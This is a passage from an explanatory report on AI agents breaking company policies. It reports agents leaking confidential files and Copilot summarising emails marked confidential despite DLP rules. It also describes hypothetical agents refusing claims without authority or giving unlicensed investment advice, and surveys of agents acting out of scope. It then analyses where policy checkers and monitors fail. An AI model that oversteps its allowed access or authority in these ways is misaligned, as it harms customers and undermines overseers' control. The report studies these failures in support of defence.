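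Sentinel's verdict matched the human reviewers' in 93% of the runs, compared with 69% for the content filter. It missed 37 violations, a recall of 88%, and raised five false alarms.

Of the 37 misses, 24 were in the risky cases, mostly ones involving important email threads or information from earlier in the session. In ten of these, Sentinel asked for clarification. These ten counted as misses because a question does not definitely stop the action, although in practice it might have been enough.

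The other 13 misses were in safe cases where the agent did something nobody had planned for. Sentinel caught only five of the 18 violations of this kind, compared with 262 of the 286 designed violations. The numbers are small, but they suggest that Sentinel is good at catching the kinds of violation its designers had in mind when they wrote the rules and much weaker on others. The lower catch rate is more worrying for a company, because its agents will also make mistakes it has not foreseen.

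All these results come from applying Sentinel to the records of finished runs. A simulation that checked each tool call before it took effect produced the same verdict on all 2,975 calls. A check takes less than a millisecond on a graph of about 100 points, so speed should not be an obstacle. The experiment could not show how an agent would react to being stopped. It might explain the problem to the user or look for another way to deliver the summary. Sentinel checks only tool calls, so it would miss confidential information in the agent's text reply.

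### When the company's records are incomplete

The 93% figure depends on complete records. Sentinel had every fact it needed, which no real company could promise. A further test removed entries from the graph at random, with 50 trials at each level of removal, and measured recall again.

Sentinel's recall averaged 87% with 90% of the entries in place, about 80% with 80%, and 52% with 50%. With no entries, it still caught 20% of the violations, because some rules depend only on whether the conversation began in an internal channel. With 80% of the entries in place, recall ranged from 57% to 98% depending on which ones were missing.

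Recall in this experiment was 100% at full coverage. The paper describes perfect recall with complete records as holding "by construction", because the rules and records were written to fit the violations in the test. Sentinel also had complete records in the main test, but its recall there was 88%. The difference must come partly from what each experiment counted. The main test scored what agents actually did, including violations that nobody had designed, while the second experiment's percentages are consistent with a count over the 60 risky cases as written. That can't be the whole explanation, since 24 of the misses in the main test were in risky cases. The second experiment is best used to show how recall changes with coverage, and the 88% to show how well the checker did.

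A checker cannot catch a violation if it lacks a fact needed to recognise it, however good its rules are. Wu and Gong conclude that keeping the records complete and current is harder than writing the rules. False alarms stayed at zero at every level of coverage, so a company would get no signal that its checker had stopped working. Wu and Gong propose that a checker should ask for clarification when it has no record of a person or document, instead of letting the action through. This would make the gaps visible but cause more interruptions.

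Some records affect recall much more than others. Removing the scope of every person and document cut recall to 40%, while removing the permitted audiences cut it only to 90%. Removing a single outside contact who appeared in many cases lowered recall by 23 percentage points. A company with limited time could first record who is outside the organisation and which documents are internal, starting with the contacts and files people use most.

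The paper describes building such records as an engineering task, because the data already exists in staff directories and document systems. That is probably true of data on whether a contractor has left. It is more doubtful for the Team Reference Sheet, whose "HR only" record was written for the test. In a company, someone in HR who leaves a planning document in a shared folder for a few days may never record who is allowed to read it, and then no checker can look that up.

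### How far the findings carry over

The prompt that discouraged questions probably raised the number of violations. The study used it because companies often deploy agents with prompts like this, but acknowledges that a more cautious one could give quite different rates. The cases also cover only office email and file sharing, and hospitals and banks have different rules and records.

The same two people designed the cases and the checker, Sentinel, which matters more for Sentinel's results than for the agents'. The agents' failures are on record, and the test has been released so others can repeat it. But Sentinel's score shows how well its rules work on the categories they were written for. Cases from an independent team would be a fairer test. Chance is a smaller concern, because when the designers repeated the test with some of the models, behaviour agreed in at least 95% of the cases.

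*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a test from Microsoft and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, provides some independent support for the wider problem. In each of its 125 simulated office tasks, an agent has to pass information to someone. The agent normally finds four items that the recipient needs and four that the recipient should not get, such as the lowest price a company would accept in a negotiation. It can read all eight, but nobody tells it which are sensitive. Sharing the sensitive items is not strictly a policy-invisible violation, because their content offers clues.

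Agents passed on at least one sensitive item in 16% to 51% of the tasks, depending on which of the nine models they used. These rates are well below the 95% in the other test, as we would expect when agents have clues, but the tests differ in too many ways for an exact comparison. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it also delivered only 53% of the information that recipients needed, so it may have leaked less partly because it shared less overall.

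Fu and colleagues also measured how caution affects an agent's usefulness, which the PhantomPolicy results do not cover. When they told GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information, its violation rate fell from 28% to 21%, but the share of needed information it delivered fell from 93% to 81%. Ordinary user behaviour had a larger effect on violations, which nearly doubled when a user tried to help by listing sources for the agent without first checking them for sensitive content. The tasks and documents were synthetic, and a language model did the scoring, with 83% to 91% agreement with human judges.

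### Sensitivity labels in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Many companies already have sensitivity labels, which are tags that mark how confidential a file or message is and can trigger controls. If HR had labelled the Team Reference Sheet, software could have stopped the sharing without any understanding of headcount planning.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, documents and chats, works with such labels. It uses the permissions of the employee who asks, so it should only draw on material that employee may open. A company can narrow this further with a DLP rule. In Microsoft's example, an invented firm labels its material Public, Internal, Confidential, Highly Confidential or Personal, and writes a rule that excludes the last two. Copilot may still list an excluded document among its sources, but it does not use the contents in its answer.

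This arrangement failed in January 2026. On 21 January, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, despite DLP rules that should have prevented it. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), from Office365ITPros, a specialist site for Microsoft administrators, quotes the advisory of 3 February in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue". The error let Copilot pick up items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders, while other folders seemed unaffected. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that the sent messages presumably included whole threads, including emails other people had written. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

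ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes Microsoft's defence that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. Microsoft added that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but conceded that Copilot had not behaved as designed. The point about access is plausible, since the emails were in the users' own folders. But the DLP rule governed what Copilot may process, not what employees may read. A company can have good reasons to restrict Copilot separately, for instance because an employee may paste a summary into a document for a wider audience. The policies were intact in the sense that their settings had not changed, but Copilot failed to apply them.

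The Copilot fault was almost the opposite of the onboarding case. Somebody had identified the rule, written it in a form that software could apply and labelled the emails. The failure was in enforcement, the last of the four points at which a company can lose a rule, and it lay in software that the customers could not inspect. More complete records or a better prompt would not have helped.

But they could have tested it. The writer at Office365ITPros sent a message labeled confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose its content. The fix had already reached his account, so the test shows how the rule behaves when it works. He asks how Microsoft's testing missed the error, given that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items. A company that relies on such a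 rule could repeat his test in each folder after every major update.

### Labels that the software could not read

Even when DLP worked as designed, it did not cover every labelled document. Until the spring of 2026, its rules for Copilot applied only to files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage services. Copilot could still process a confidential file with the same label if it was stored on an employee's laptop.

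Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), a 19 February notice to administrators, explains why. The component that checked a file's label looked it up online, using the file's address in SharePoint or OneDrive, and a file on a laptop has no such address. Microsoft changed the Office programs to pass the label directly to the component. The rules then apply to labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever people keep them, and companies don't have to rewrite anything. The rollout began in April, and after several delays Microsoft expected to complete it by the end of June.

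The gap is a small commercial example of the problem that Wu and Gong describe. The company had recorded the deciding fact, but the software that needed it could not access it. The repair also resembles theirs, because Microsoft gave the enforcement software the missing fact and did not change the model. The extension was not a fix for the January fault, although the two became public within weeks of each other. Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* (2026) treats them as separate, and Microsoft attributes the extension to customers who wanted more consistent protection.

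Other gaps were smaller. According to Microsoft's documentation, the rules did not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and DLP could not scan files uploaded directly into a Copilot prompt. Rule changes could take up to four hours to apply, so an administrator who tested a new rule after ten minutes might conclude that it didn't work.

Labels can also follow information into new documents, which matters for the combined summary for Tom. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026), a consultant's account of the feature, reports that files generated by Copilot have inherited the highest label among their sources since a release on 1 July 2026. In Kusenberg's demonstration with invented data, Copilot wrote a report from a highly confidential conversation, and the report received the same label without him setting one. A summary file based on a labelled financial report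 would likewise carry that report's label, and a DLP rule on outgoing documents could then block it. Label inheritance is a simpler version of Sentinel's list of what the agent has read.

These controls depend on someone having labelled the source. IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview* notes that data loss prevention (DLP) policies in Purview, the Microsoft product that contains the controls, cannot catch sensitive data that nobody has labelled. That is true of rules based on labels. Microsoft's DLP can also recognise patterns such as card numbers in what a user types to Copilot, but this does not identify a sensitive file in storage. In December 2026, Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* reported that Microsoft was planning a control for Cowork, another of its AI tools. The control, expected in January 2027,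 would keep unlabelled files and emails out of Cowork's answers if software had already classified them as sensitive.

Automatic classification would probably help with the Team Reference Sheet, since a classifier can recognise content like pay guidance. It would help less with emails to the John Chen who no longer works for the company, because document labels don't record that he has left. Software that checks those emails also needs the company's list of current contacts.

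## How agents breach record-keeping, privacy and other compliance rules

In the onboarding example, the agent breached a rule by sharing a file. An agent can also breach a compliance rule because of how its builder set it up, even if it handles every request correctly. For example, if it saves every conversation in permanent memory, it will eventually hold customers' details past the date when the company should have deleted them.

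Many compliance policies exist to carry out a legal duty, so breaking the policy can also break the law. A retention schedule, for example, puts into practice Article 5 of the GDPR, which lets an organisation keep personal data (information about an identifiable person) only as long as it needs them. But if a company's policy is to delete job applications after six months and an agent keeps one for seven, the agent has broken the policy though perhaps not the law, which sets no number of months. The extra month would still be hard to defend, because the company had decided it needed applications for only six.

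Regulators have started to explain how existing law applies to agents. In February 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published a guide titled *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) covers similar topics in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its January 2026 report on agents. For American brokers, the main text is the *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the industry body that regulates them.

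All three hold companies responsible under existing rules for what their agents do. Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, similarly says in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* that a broker that adopts AI still has the same duty to supervise its business.

These documents are better evidence of what a regulator would examine than of how it would rule. A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the ICO report is not formal guidance. The AEPD does not assess any specific deployment, and much of what FINRA writes about AI lists things firms may want to consider.

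### Memory and logs that outlast a deletion date

A travel insurer might use an agent to handle claims. A customer breaks her ankle on holiday and sends in a medical certificate. The insurer's policy is to delete medical documents one year after a claim closes, which implements the GDPR's storage limitation rule, Article 5(1)(e).

The agent reads the certificate, pays the claim and saves a summary as an example for similar claims. Its log also stores the certificate's full text, because it records everything the model read. A year later the claims system deletes the original on schedule. The summary and the logged text remain, because nobody added the agent's memory or logs to the retention schedule.

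A language model does not retain information from earlier sessions on its own, as the AEPD explains, so builders give agents a long-term memory that can hold facts about users, past cases and refined instructions for a task. Logs are stored separately and are meant for finding faults and checking what the agent did. Both the memory and the logs can contain personal data, but a retention schedule written for the claims system may not cover either.

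When several agents share one model, the component that runs it may also log all their prompts together. That log could then contain the customer's claim, her complaint about a late payment and her application for a job at the insurer, which the company otherwise keeps separate. The AEPD considers this more serious when an outside provider runs the component, because a leak would expose more about each person.

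Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. To comply, the insurer has to find every copy. The AEPD therefore wants companies to design agent memory from the start so that staff can search it and delete from it. It also recommends separate expiry dates for different kinds of data, and separate memories for different tasks or cases. If the ankle claim has its own memory, the insurer can delete that memory along with the certificate. Telling the agent to ignore the old case would not be enough, because the data would still be stored.

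### Records that the company has to keep

The opposite mistake is losing records the law requires a company to keep. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4, for example, requires brokers to keep copies of communications about their business for at least three years.

Suppose a broker's archive captures email and staff chat. A builder launches an agent that answers clients in a new chat window. The archive does not cover this window, and the chat provider deletes conversations after 30 days. The agent's answers may all be accurate and polite, but after that the broker has no copy to give an examiner. The agent's memory is a poor substitute because agents often save space by condensing earlier exchanges into summaries, which don't preserve the exact messages sent to clients.

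It is less clear how much of an agent's other text a broker has to keep. In July 2026 the law firm Duane Morris, in *Compliance Insights For Broker-Dealers In The Age Of AI*, listed the legal status of prompts and outputs among the questions that firms have to address on their own. A message to a client seems easy to classify, since it is a business communication whoever or whatever wrote it, but the instructions an employee typed to produce it and the drafts the agent discarded are harder.

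FINRA suggests that monitoring whether an AI tool works and complies with the rules may include storing logs of prompts and outputs and recording which model version was in use. A broker that takes this as a reason to keep everything indefinitely is less likely to lose a required record, but it then has to justify and protect a large store of client data.

### Old data put to a new use

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with those purposes. Article 5(1)(c) adds that the data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". Company policies usually turn these requirements into rules about which teams may use which data, and for what.

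The insurer collected the medical certificate to assess a claim. Months later, the marketing team asks the same agent to write renewal offers using whatever the company knows about each customer. Because the agent also processes claims, its account can open claim files. It searches for the customer's name, finds the ankle claim and leaves her out of an offer for winter sports cover.

An ordinary access check won't catch this, because it doesn't test what the agent will use the file for. A human reviewer is also unlikely to notice, because the offers sent contain no medical details and the customer who was left out receives nothing. Article 9 also prohibits the use of health data unless a specific exception applies. The ICO warns that an agent may infer such data even when its task doesn't involve them, for example from a customer's request for wheelchair assistance.

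A builder could try to avoid the problem by defining the agent's purpose broadly, for example as "improving customer service", but the ICO lists overly broad purposes among the new risks of agents. It also says that companies should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. Some of the people the ICO consulted favoured more open access, arguing that context helps an agent learn and gives more personal results. That is probably true, but a slightly better renewal letter is a weak reason to let an agent read medical files, because the legal test is whether the agent needs the data for its stated purpose.

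The tools a builder provides also affect how much data an agent uses. The AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. An agent could download the list, which exposes everyone on it, or ask the organiser about that one employee. An agent with a download tool and no way to contact the organiser will download the list.

Using an agent does not always create a new purpose. If an agent replaces an employee who booked business travel, and uses the same services in the same way, the AEPD sees no additional use of data and therefore no need for a new legal justification. An agent could use less data than the employee did. The builder has to compare what the agent reads with what people read when they did the job. If the company wants to use the data for a new purpose, it must first establish that the law allows this, tell the people concerned and, if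 the risk to them is high, carry out a formal assessment.

### Personal data sent to a model or tool provider

Under the GDPR, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is an outside company that handles the data on the controller's behalf. Article 28 requires a contract between them that binds the processor to act only on the controller's documented instructions. Article 44 allows personal data to leave the European Economic Area only under the conditions in that chapter of the GDPR, for example when the European Commission has found that the destination country protects data adequately. Companies commonly carry out these duties by keeping lists of approved vendors and countries.

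If an outside company runs the agent's model, that company receives the contents of every file the agent opens. The insurer's agent therefore sends the medical certificate to the model provider when it reads the file, before it writes to anyone. A checkpoint that inspects outgoing email would not detect this transfer. The problem does not arise if the insurer runs the whole agent on its own machines.

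Agents also use other outside services, whose legal role depends on what they receive and why. The examples below illustrate several situations the AEPD considers.

| What the outside service does | Example | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies or handles non-personal information, with no link to a user | Looks up a clinic's opening hours | No role under data protection law |
| Handles non-personal text but keeps a history for each user, as part of the service | Translates policy terms and remembers an employee's earlier requests | Processor |
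| Handles personal data for the company's task | Runs the model that reads a medical certificate | Processor |
| Receives personal data for its own separate task | An insurer receives treatment costs from a clinic's agent | A controller in its own right |

A small technical change can move a service from one row to another or bring in a new company. A builder might switch to a cheaper model that runs in another country, or add a translation tool because some certificates are in Portuguese. Either change can breach the vendor policy as soon as it is made. If the agent can choose its own services, the builder may not even know which companies receive data. The AEPD recommends limiting the agent to a catalogue of approved services. It also warns that an agent might accept a service's terms on a user's behalf, creating a legal relationship that nobody at the company intended.

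A contract is not enough if its terms allow too much. A provider might use customers' data to retrain its models, which is a separate purpose that needs its own justification. FINRA advises brokers to check how their vendors use generative AI, and to consider contract terms that keep customers' sensitive information out of a vendor's open-source AI tools. It also advises them to review default settings and assess any other companies that handle data for the vendor. This advice is also useful for existing contracts, since an agreement signed for document storage may not cover an AI feature the vendor added later.

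When a data transfer to another country lacks the required safeguards, the AEPD tells companies to consider redesigning the agent or choosing a different one. A better prompt would not prevent the transfer, because the model provider receives the data before the model processes the prompt.

### Decisions and advice reserved for people

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions the person has explicitly consented to. In those two cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision.

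An insurer might have a policy that only a claims handler may refuse a claim. To clear a backlog, the agent's builder gives it tools for closing claims and sending letters. The agent finds an undated certificate and refuses the claim. The refusal may be correct under the terms of the insurance, but the agent had no authority to make it. The builder created the conflict by connecting both tools without an approval step.

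Article 22 doesn't cover every automated action. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that selects events and sends employees summaries based on their declared interests, which doesn't involve the kind of decision the article covers. In harder cases, the AEPD considers whether a decision significantly affects a person's circumstances or choices, has a lasting effect, or leads to exclusion or discrimination. Refusing to pay a €40,000 hospital bill would almost certainly count, but refusing a €60 taxi fare is more debatable, and the insurer's legal team should settle that question before launch.

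Adding a human does not necessarily solve the problem. Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services* summarises a scale from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators. The scale separates systems that act only after a person approves from those that act unless a person objects. Suppose the insurer's agent sends each refusal after an hour unless a claims handler stops it. If the handler is at lunch, nobody has considered the claim, and it would be hard to argue that a human took part in the decision.

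The AEPD asks whether the reviewer has the authority to change the outcome, the knowledge and information to judge it, enough time, and freedom from pressure to agree. It also warns companies against blaming the reviewer for faults in the system's design.

Rules on automated decisions can differ between countries. According to *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Howes Percival, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some restrictions on these decisions. The ICO says companies must still tell people about important automated decisions and let them contest a decision and ask for a human. An insurer with customers in London and Madrid may therefore need different settings for the same agent.

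Professional rules can restrict who gives advice as well as who makes decisions. People who work for American brokers generally have to register for the kind of securities business they do, and FINRA's Rule 3110 requires the firm to have a reasonably designed system for supervising its business. The builder of a broker's AI agent might intend it only to explain fees, but do nothing to prevent it from giving investment advice. If a client then asks whether she should sell her shares before she retires, an agent prompted to be as helpful as possible could recommend selling half.

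FINRA warns that agents may exceed their intended authority and may lack the specialist knowledge a task requires. It suggests that firms consider where to involve a person and how to restrict what an agent can do. *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes agents that execute trades with varying levels of human oversight, and in it FINRA asks firms for feedback to inform future guidance. The details are likely to change, so a builder who copies last year's approval rule may need to check it again.

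### When two policies conflict

The insurer's audit policy requires a log of everything an agent reads, does and writes, and the company keeps these logs for seven years so that auditors can reconstruct any refused claim. Its privacy policy requires staff to delete medical documents one year after a claim closes. The log contains the text of the customer's certificate, so when the year is up, the company breaks the privacy policy if it keeps the text and the audit policy if it deletes it. Giving the agent both policies would not help, because no action available to it satisfies both.

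The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, describes logs as a safeguard, because they let a company trace what happened, and as a risk, because they can leak or be used for other purposes. It recommends keeping detailed records of the data an agent uses, but also a selective "no log" policy for components that several tasks share. Under that policy, the component that runs the model would record only where a request came from and what type it was, while the claims process would keep the contents in its own log. This reduces the number of copies, but the insurer still has to decide how long to keep the claims log.

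The insurer could delete the certificate's text after one year and keep, for seven years, a short record of which document the agent read, which rule it applied and who approved the result. That works if auditors can do their job without the text. The legal department may object that a customer could sue in the third year. The GDPR's erasure rules make an exception for data that a company needs for legal claims, so the insurer might keep the full text only for disputed cases.

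A builder could program any of these arrangements but has no authority to choose among them. The choice depends on where the seven-year requirement came from. If a law requires the insurer to keep the full text that long, the privacy team has to change its schedule. If somebody in audit picked the number years ago because it seemed safe, audit can shorten it. The builder probably doesn't know which is true, and the audit, privacy and legal teams will have to defend the result to a regulator or a court.

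Human resources may need to take part too, because the log records what each claims handler asked the agent and when. The AEPD warns that such records can become excessive surveillance of the system's users. If these departments never discuss the log, the logging software's default retention period applies, which nobody at the insurer may have chosen.

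## Why company policies do not reach the people who build agents

The insurer's builder would have to speak to four departments to settle how long to keep a single log. Much simpler agents can involve just as many departments. Suppose a sales manager at a company that sells ovens and dishwashers to restaurants wants an agent to follow up on unanswered quotes. She sets one up in an afternoon with a tool included in the company's sales software. The agent reads the customer database, writes a friendly reminder and can offer a discount to close the sale.

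At least five rules apply to it:

- Finance has to approve any discount above 10%.
- Nobody may send offers to customers who have refused marketing email. The privacy team keeps the list.
- The records team requires a copy of every message about a quote.
- IT security has to approve any new connection to the customer database.
- When a customer is in a legal dispute with the company, salespeople leave all contact to the lawyers. Nobody has ever written this down.

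The manager knows the discount rule because she applies it every week, and she puts it in the prompt. She doesn't want to break the other four rules, but she launches the agent without including them.

### Rules with many owners

Finance has a table of approval limits, the privacy team has a page on the intranet, and the records team has a thirty-page schedule. Nobody has a list of every policy that applies to software that emails customers, because until recently nobody needed one.

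Employees cope with scattered rules because they learn one job over months, mostly from colleagues who correct them. But an agent often takes over parts of several jobs. A sales assistant used to send the reminders that the agent now sends, and each time she checked the privacy team's list and filed a copy. The manager never saw those steps and so didn't know the agent needed them.

The best available evidence is on a related question, who is responsible for agents. In a survey for the AI software company Dataiku, Harris Poll asked 685 chief information officers (CIOs) in eight countries who is responsible when an agent makes a bad decision. Their answers were split between central IT, data teams, security leads and cross-departmental groups, none of which got more than a quarter, according to Alliancy's *Les DSI dépassés par les déploiements d'agents IA qu'ils ne maîtrisent plus*. A report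 by the data company Veeam found a similar spread, and some companies admitted that several groups share the responsibility with no real structure. Help Net Security's *Only 7% of companies are ready for the AI agents they deployed* (2026) adds that confidence in spotting a misbehaving agent was higher where the security chief was responsible for the problem, though higher confidence may not mean better detection.

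These answers suggest that many companies have not decided who is responsible for their agents. Even if such a company has a clear policy handbook, a builder may not know whom to ask which rules apply.

### Unwritten and outdated rules

People mention the rule against contacting customers in a dispute only when somebody is about to break it. A salesperson says he is going to call a certain restaurant, and a colleague tells him not to. The agent sends its reminders at six in the morning without mentioning them to anyone, so nobody brings up the rule.

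Asking the right department may not help either. If the manager asks the legal team which policies apply to customer emails, a lawyer will probably send her the written ones. The lawyers may consider staying away from disputes common sense, and so forget that it is a rule they need to tell people.

Written rules may be out of date, like the internal wiki behind the wrong advice at Amazon. Suppose finance lowered the discount limit from 15% to 10% last year in an email to managers, but the handbook still says 15%. A builder from IT who looks up the limit there will give the agent the wrong one, even though he was right to check.

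Nobody knows how much of a typical company's policy is unwritten or out of date. This would be hard to measure with a questionnaire, because respondents may not know the customs of other departments.

### Rules that address employees

Many rules specify what staff must do or know. Suppose the company also requires staff to complete privacy training before they open customer records. An agent can't take the training. The sales manager could conclude that the agent may not open the records, that the rule doesn't apply because software isn't staff, or that her own training covers whatever she builds. Whoever wrote the rule never considered the question. If the manager has to answer it alone, she will be tempted to choose a reading that lets her go ahead.

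The privacy team could give a better answer because it knows what the training is for. If the training teaches people to ignore the notes field, where colleagues sometimes record a customer's illness or divorce, the agent should have no access to that field.

Rules about results are easier to apply to agents than rules about the person doing the work. A ban on emailing offers to people who have refused them applies whether a person or an agent sends the email. When a rule depends on a person's training, seniority or discretion, somebody has to decide on an equivalent for software.

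The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found signs that companies have not done this for access. *Enterprises Are in Time to Trust Phase* (2026) describes traditional access management as built around humans and unable to keep up with agents. In the survey, which the identity company Strata commissioned, 84% of organisations doubted that they could pass a compliance audit focused on agents' behaviour or access controls. Doubts about an audit can have many causes, so the result is only indirect evidence that the wording of policies is to blame.

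### Builders outside IT

An IT department usually has a routine for launching software, with a change request, a security check and people to call. A sales manager who builds an agent has no such routine, and she may not know that she is building one.

The integration company Workato commissioned Censuswide to survey 1,001 American IT decision-makers in May 2026, all at vice-president level or above in organisations with more than 1,000 employees. UAI Notícias' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) reports that business units and employees deploy a third of agents directly, without IT oversight. Six in ten respondents agreed that IT had never formally approved most of the agents in use at their organisation. The two results are compatible because IT can oversee an agent without having approved it. A similar share said their team knew less about how the agents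 work than employees elsewhere in the company.

Similarly, 84% of the CIOs in the Dataiku survey said that employees build agents and AI applications faster than IT can govern them.

These builders include technical staff as well as salespeople. In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance ran a separate survey of 418 IT and security professionals for Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents. *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports that respondents most often found unknown agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%), followed by language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%), purchased software with built-in automation (40%), and workflows created by developers (40%). Scripting environments and developer workflows are mostly used by technical staff, who presumably know how to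 contact the IT department.

If IT built every agent, the builders would overlook different rules. An IT builder would probably remember to get approval for the database connection but might never have heard of the discount limit. CIOs don't seem to want IT to do all the building. In the Dataiku survey, 91% of them preferred to let business teams build their own agents within a common framework, though Dataiku sells a platform for doing that.

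### Vendors who never see the customer's rules

The sales manager's tool came from a vendor, which may have written most of the agent's instructions and chosen its default settings for thousands of customers. The vendor can plan for laws that apply to all of them, for example by including an unsubscribe link, but it cannot know about the 10% limit or the dispute with a restaurant in Lyon.

A good vendor provides a settings page where the customer can enter limits from its own policies. Somebody at the customer's company then has to know that the page exists and which rules belong on it. Each side can easily assume that the other has dealt with this, because the vendor expects the customer to configure the product, and the customer's manager expects a product from a well-known vendor to be ready for use.

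A company may also get an agent without deciding to launch one, when a vendor adds it to a product the company already uses. CSA's result for built-in automation suggests that companies do find agents in such products. When products are combined, it is even harder to tell who should have checked the rules. In a survey by Salt Security, which sells security for software interfaces, 77% of respondents said their agents chain actions across other agents, tools and interfaces "in sequences no single team designed in advance", as ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* puts it. If the reminder agent passes a reply to a second vendor's scheduling agent, each vendor may have tested only its own agent.

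Companies mostly expect to take the blame themselves when something goes wrong. Three in four executives in the Workato survey thought IT leadership would have to answer for an agent that broke internal policy, exposed data or harmed a customer, more than twice the share who would blame the vendor. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio goes further, saying in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) that "the vendor is never the answer". This is reasonable advice about internal policies, which only the customer can know, but it overstates the law, because a vendor that processes personal data has legal duties of its own.

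### The cost of asking

Suppose the manager does suspect that IT security would want to look at her agent. She asks, and learns that the next review slot is in five weeks.

The closest thing to interview research on this situation is AWS's *Reimagine 2026*, which draws on confidential conversations with 154 executives at 128 organisations over nine months. According to Markovic's summary in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (2026), some of these organisations still apply reviews designed for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. The AWS report describes policy in that situation as "pushing it underground".

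AWS sells the services that many of these experiments run on, so it benefits from quick approvals. The interviews were also with executives, who were describing what their teams do. Still, the explanation agrees with research on workplace security that long predates AI agents.

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The decision depended largely on what each employee personally expected to gain or lose by complying. Staff tolerated the effort up to a point, then complied less. The title refers to this limited amount of effort, which a company can use up on trivial rules. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*, analysed interviews with 126 employees about their reasons for not complying, and identified a perceived conflict between security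 and productive work. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse later coined the term "shadow security" for the practices that staff devise for themselves when the official ones don't fit their work.

Pressure from senior management makes it harder for the people building agents to stop and ask about company policy. In the Dataiku survey, 87% of CIOs said senior management had tied their jobs to results from AI. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) reports that 90% of business decision-makers were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them. According to AAP, that study covered 804 people at companies that had revenue of at least $500 million and were already using agents. Rubrik, which supported the study, sells software that monitors agents and undoes their mistakes.

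In other surveys, respondents report that companies do hold agents back. *Cybersecurity Concerns Slow AI Agent Adoption* (24x7) reports that 98% of cybersecurity respondents in a survey by the access-management vendor Apono said security and data concerns had slowed deployments, added review steps or reduced the scope of projects. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a survey of 202 IT and security leaders that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) conducted for the security vendor Cequence. In that survey, about 30% of pilots had stalled, and security risk was a major factor in almost half of these.

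This can be true even while some builders launch without asking, because a company can delay the projects its reviewers see while others never reach them. If security concerns often stop pilots, a builder with a deadline has one more reason not to tell the reviewers.

### From employees to builders

The older research applies best to the builder's decision whether to ask. If the sales manager asks, she waits five weeks, while the benefit goes to the privacy team and to customers she will never meet. If she has to approach five departments, she may well ask two and then launch. The compliance budget suggests making it easier to ask and saving the long reviews for agents that could do serious damage, but gives little support for reminding builders again that policies matter.

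Her own workarounds would resemble shadow security too. She might tell the agent never to write to three restaurants she remembers as difficult. This is sensible and may cover some of the disputes, but the legal department doesn't know about her rule and won't think to tell her when a fourth dispute begins. An employee who follows a homemade rule can also adjust it when something seems odd, while the agent has only the names she typed.

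The comparison is weaker in other respects, because research into why employees disregard policies is mainly about rules they have some idea of. A builder who has never heard of the records rule leaves it out without weighing the pros and cons. The research can explain why she doesn't look for the rule, but even a builder with unlimited patience could miss one that no one has written down.

A builder can also do the work of following a rule once, before launch, while an employee has to do it every time the rule applies. An employee who lapses today can do better tomorrow, but a builder's omission affects every email until somebody changes the agent. Once she connects the agent to the privacy team's list, nobody needs to remember the rule for each message. Two hours of her work can replace thousands of small checks, so a company can justify asking more of a builder than of an employee on an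 ordinary day.

These studies are small and come from conventional workplaces, and nobody interviewed was building an agent. Seventeen interviews can show why people behave as they do, but they are too few to show how common the behaviour is.

### Pilots that gain new powers

In another version of this case, the manager waits and IT security approves her agent, which at that time only drafts reminders that she reads and sends herself. After a month of good drafts, she lets the agent send them. In the spring a colleague adds the discount tool, and in the summer somebody connects the agent to the complaints inbox to give fuller answers. Each change takes a few minutes and looks like an improvement to something the company has already approved. By autumn the approval covers only a small part of what the agent does.

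According to Nandakumara, companies find it hard to say what a new agent should be allowed to do, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." The article that quotes him also cites a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of those surveyed, 70% said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have required human approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

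The 70% figure is weaker evidence for this cause than it looks. It may include new agents that started with more authority, as well as old ones that gained it. Some companies may also have reviewed the change and decided the agent's performance justified it.

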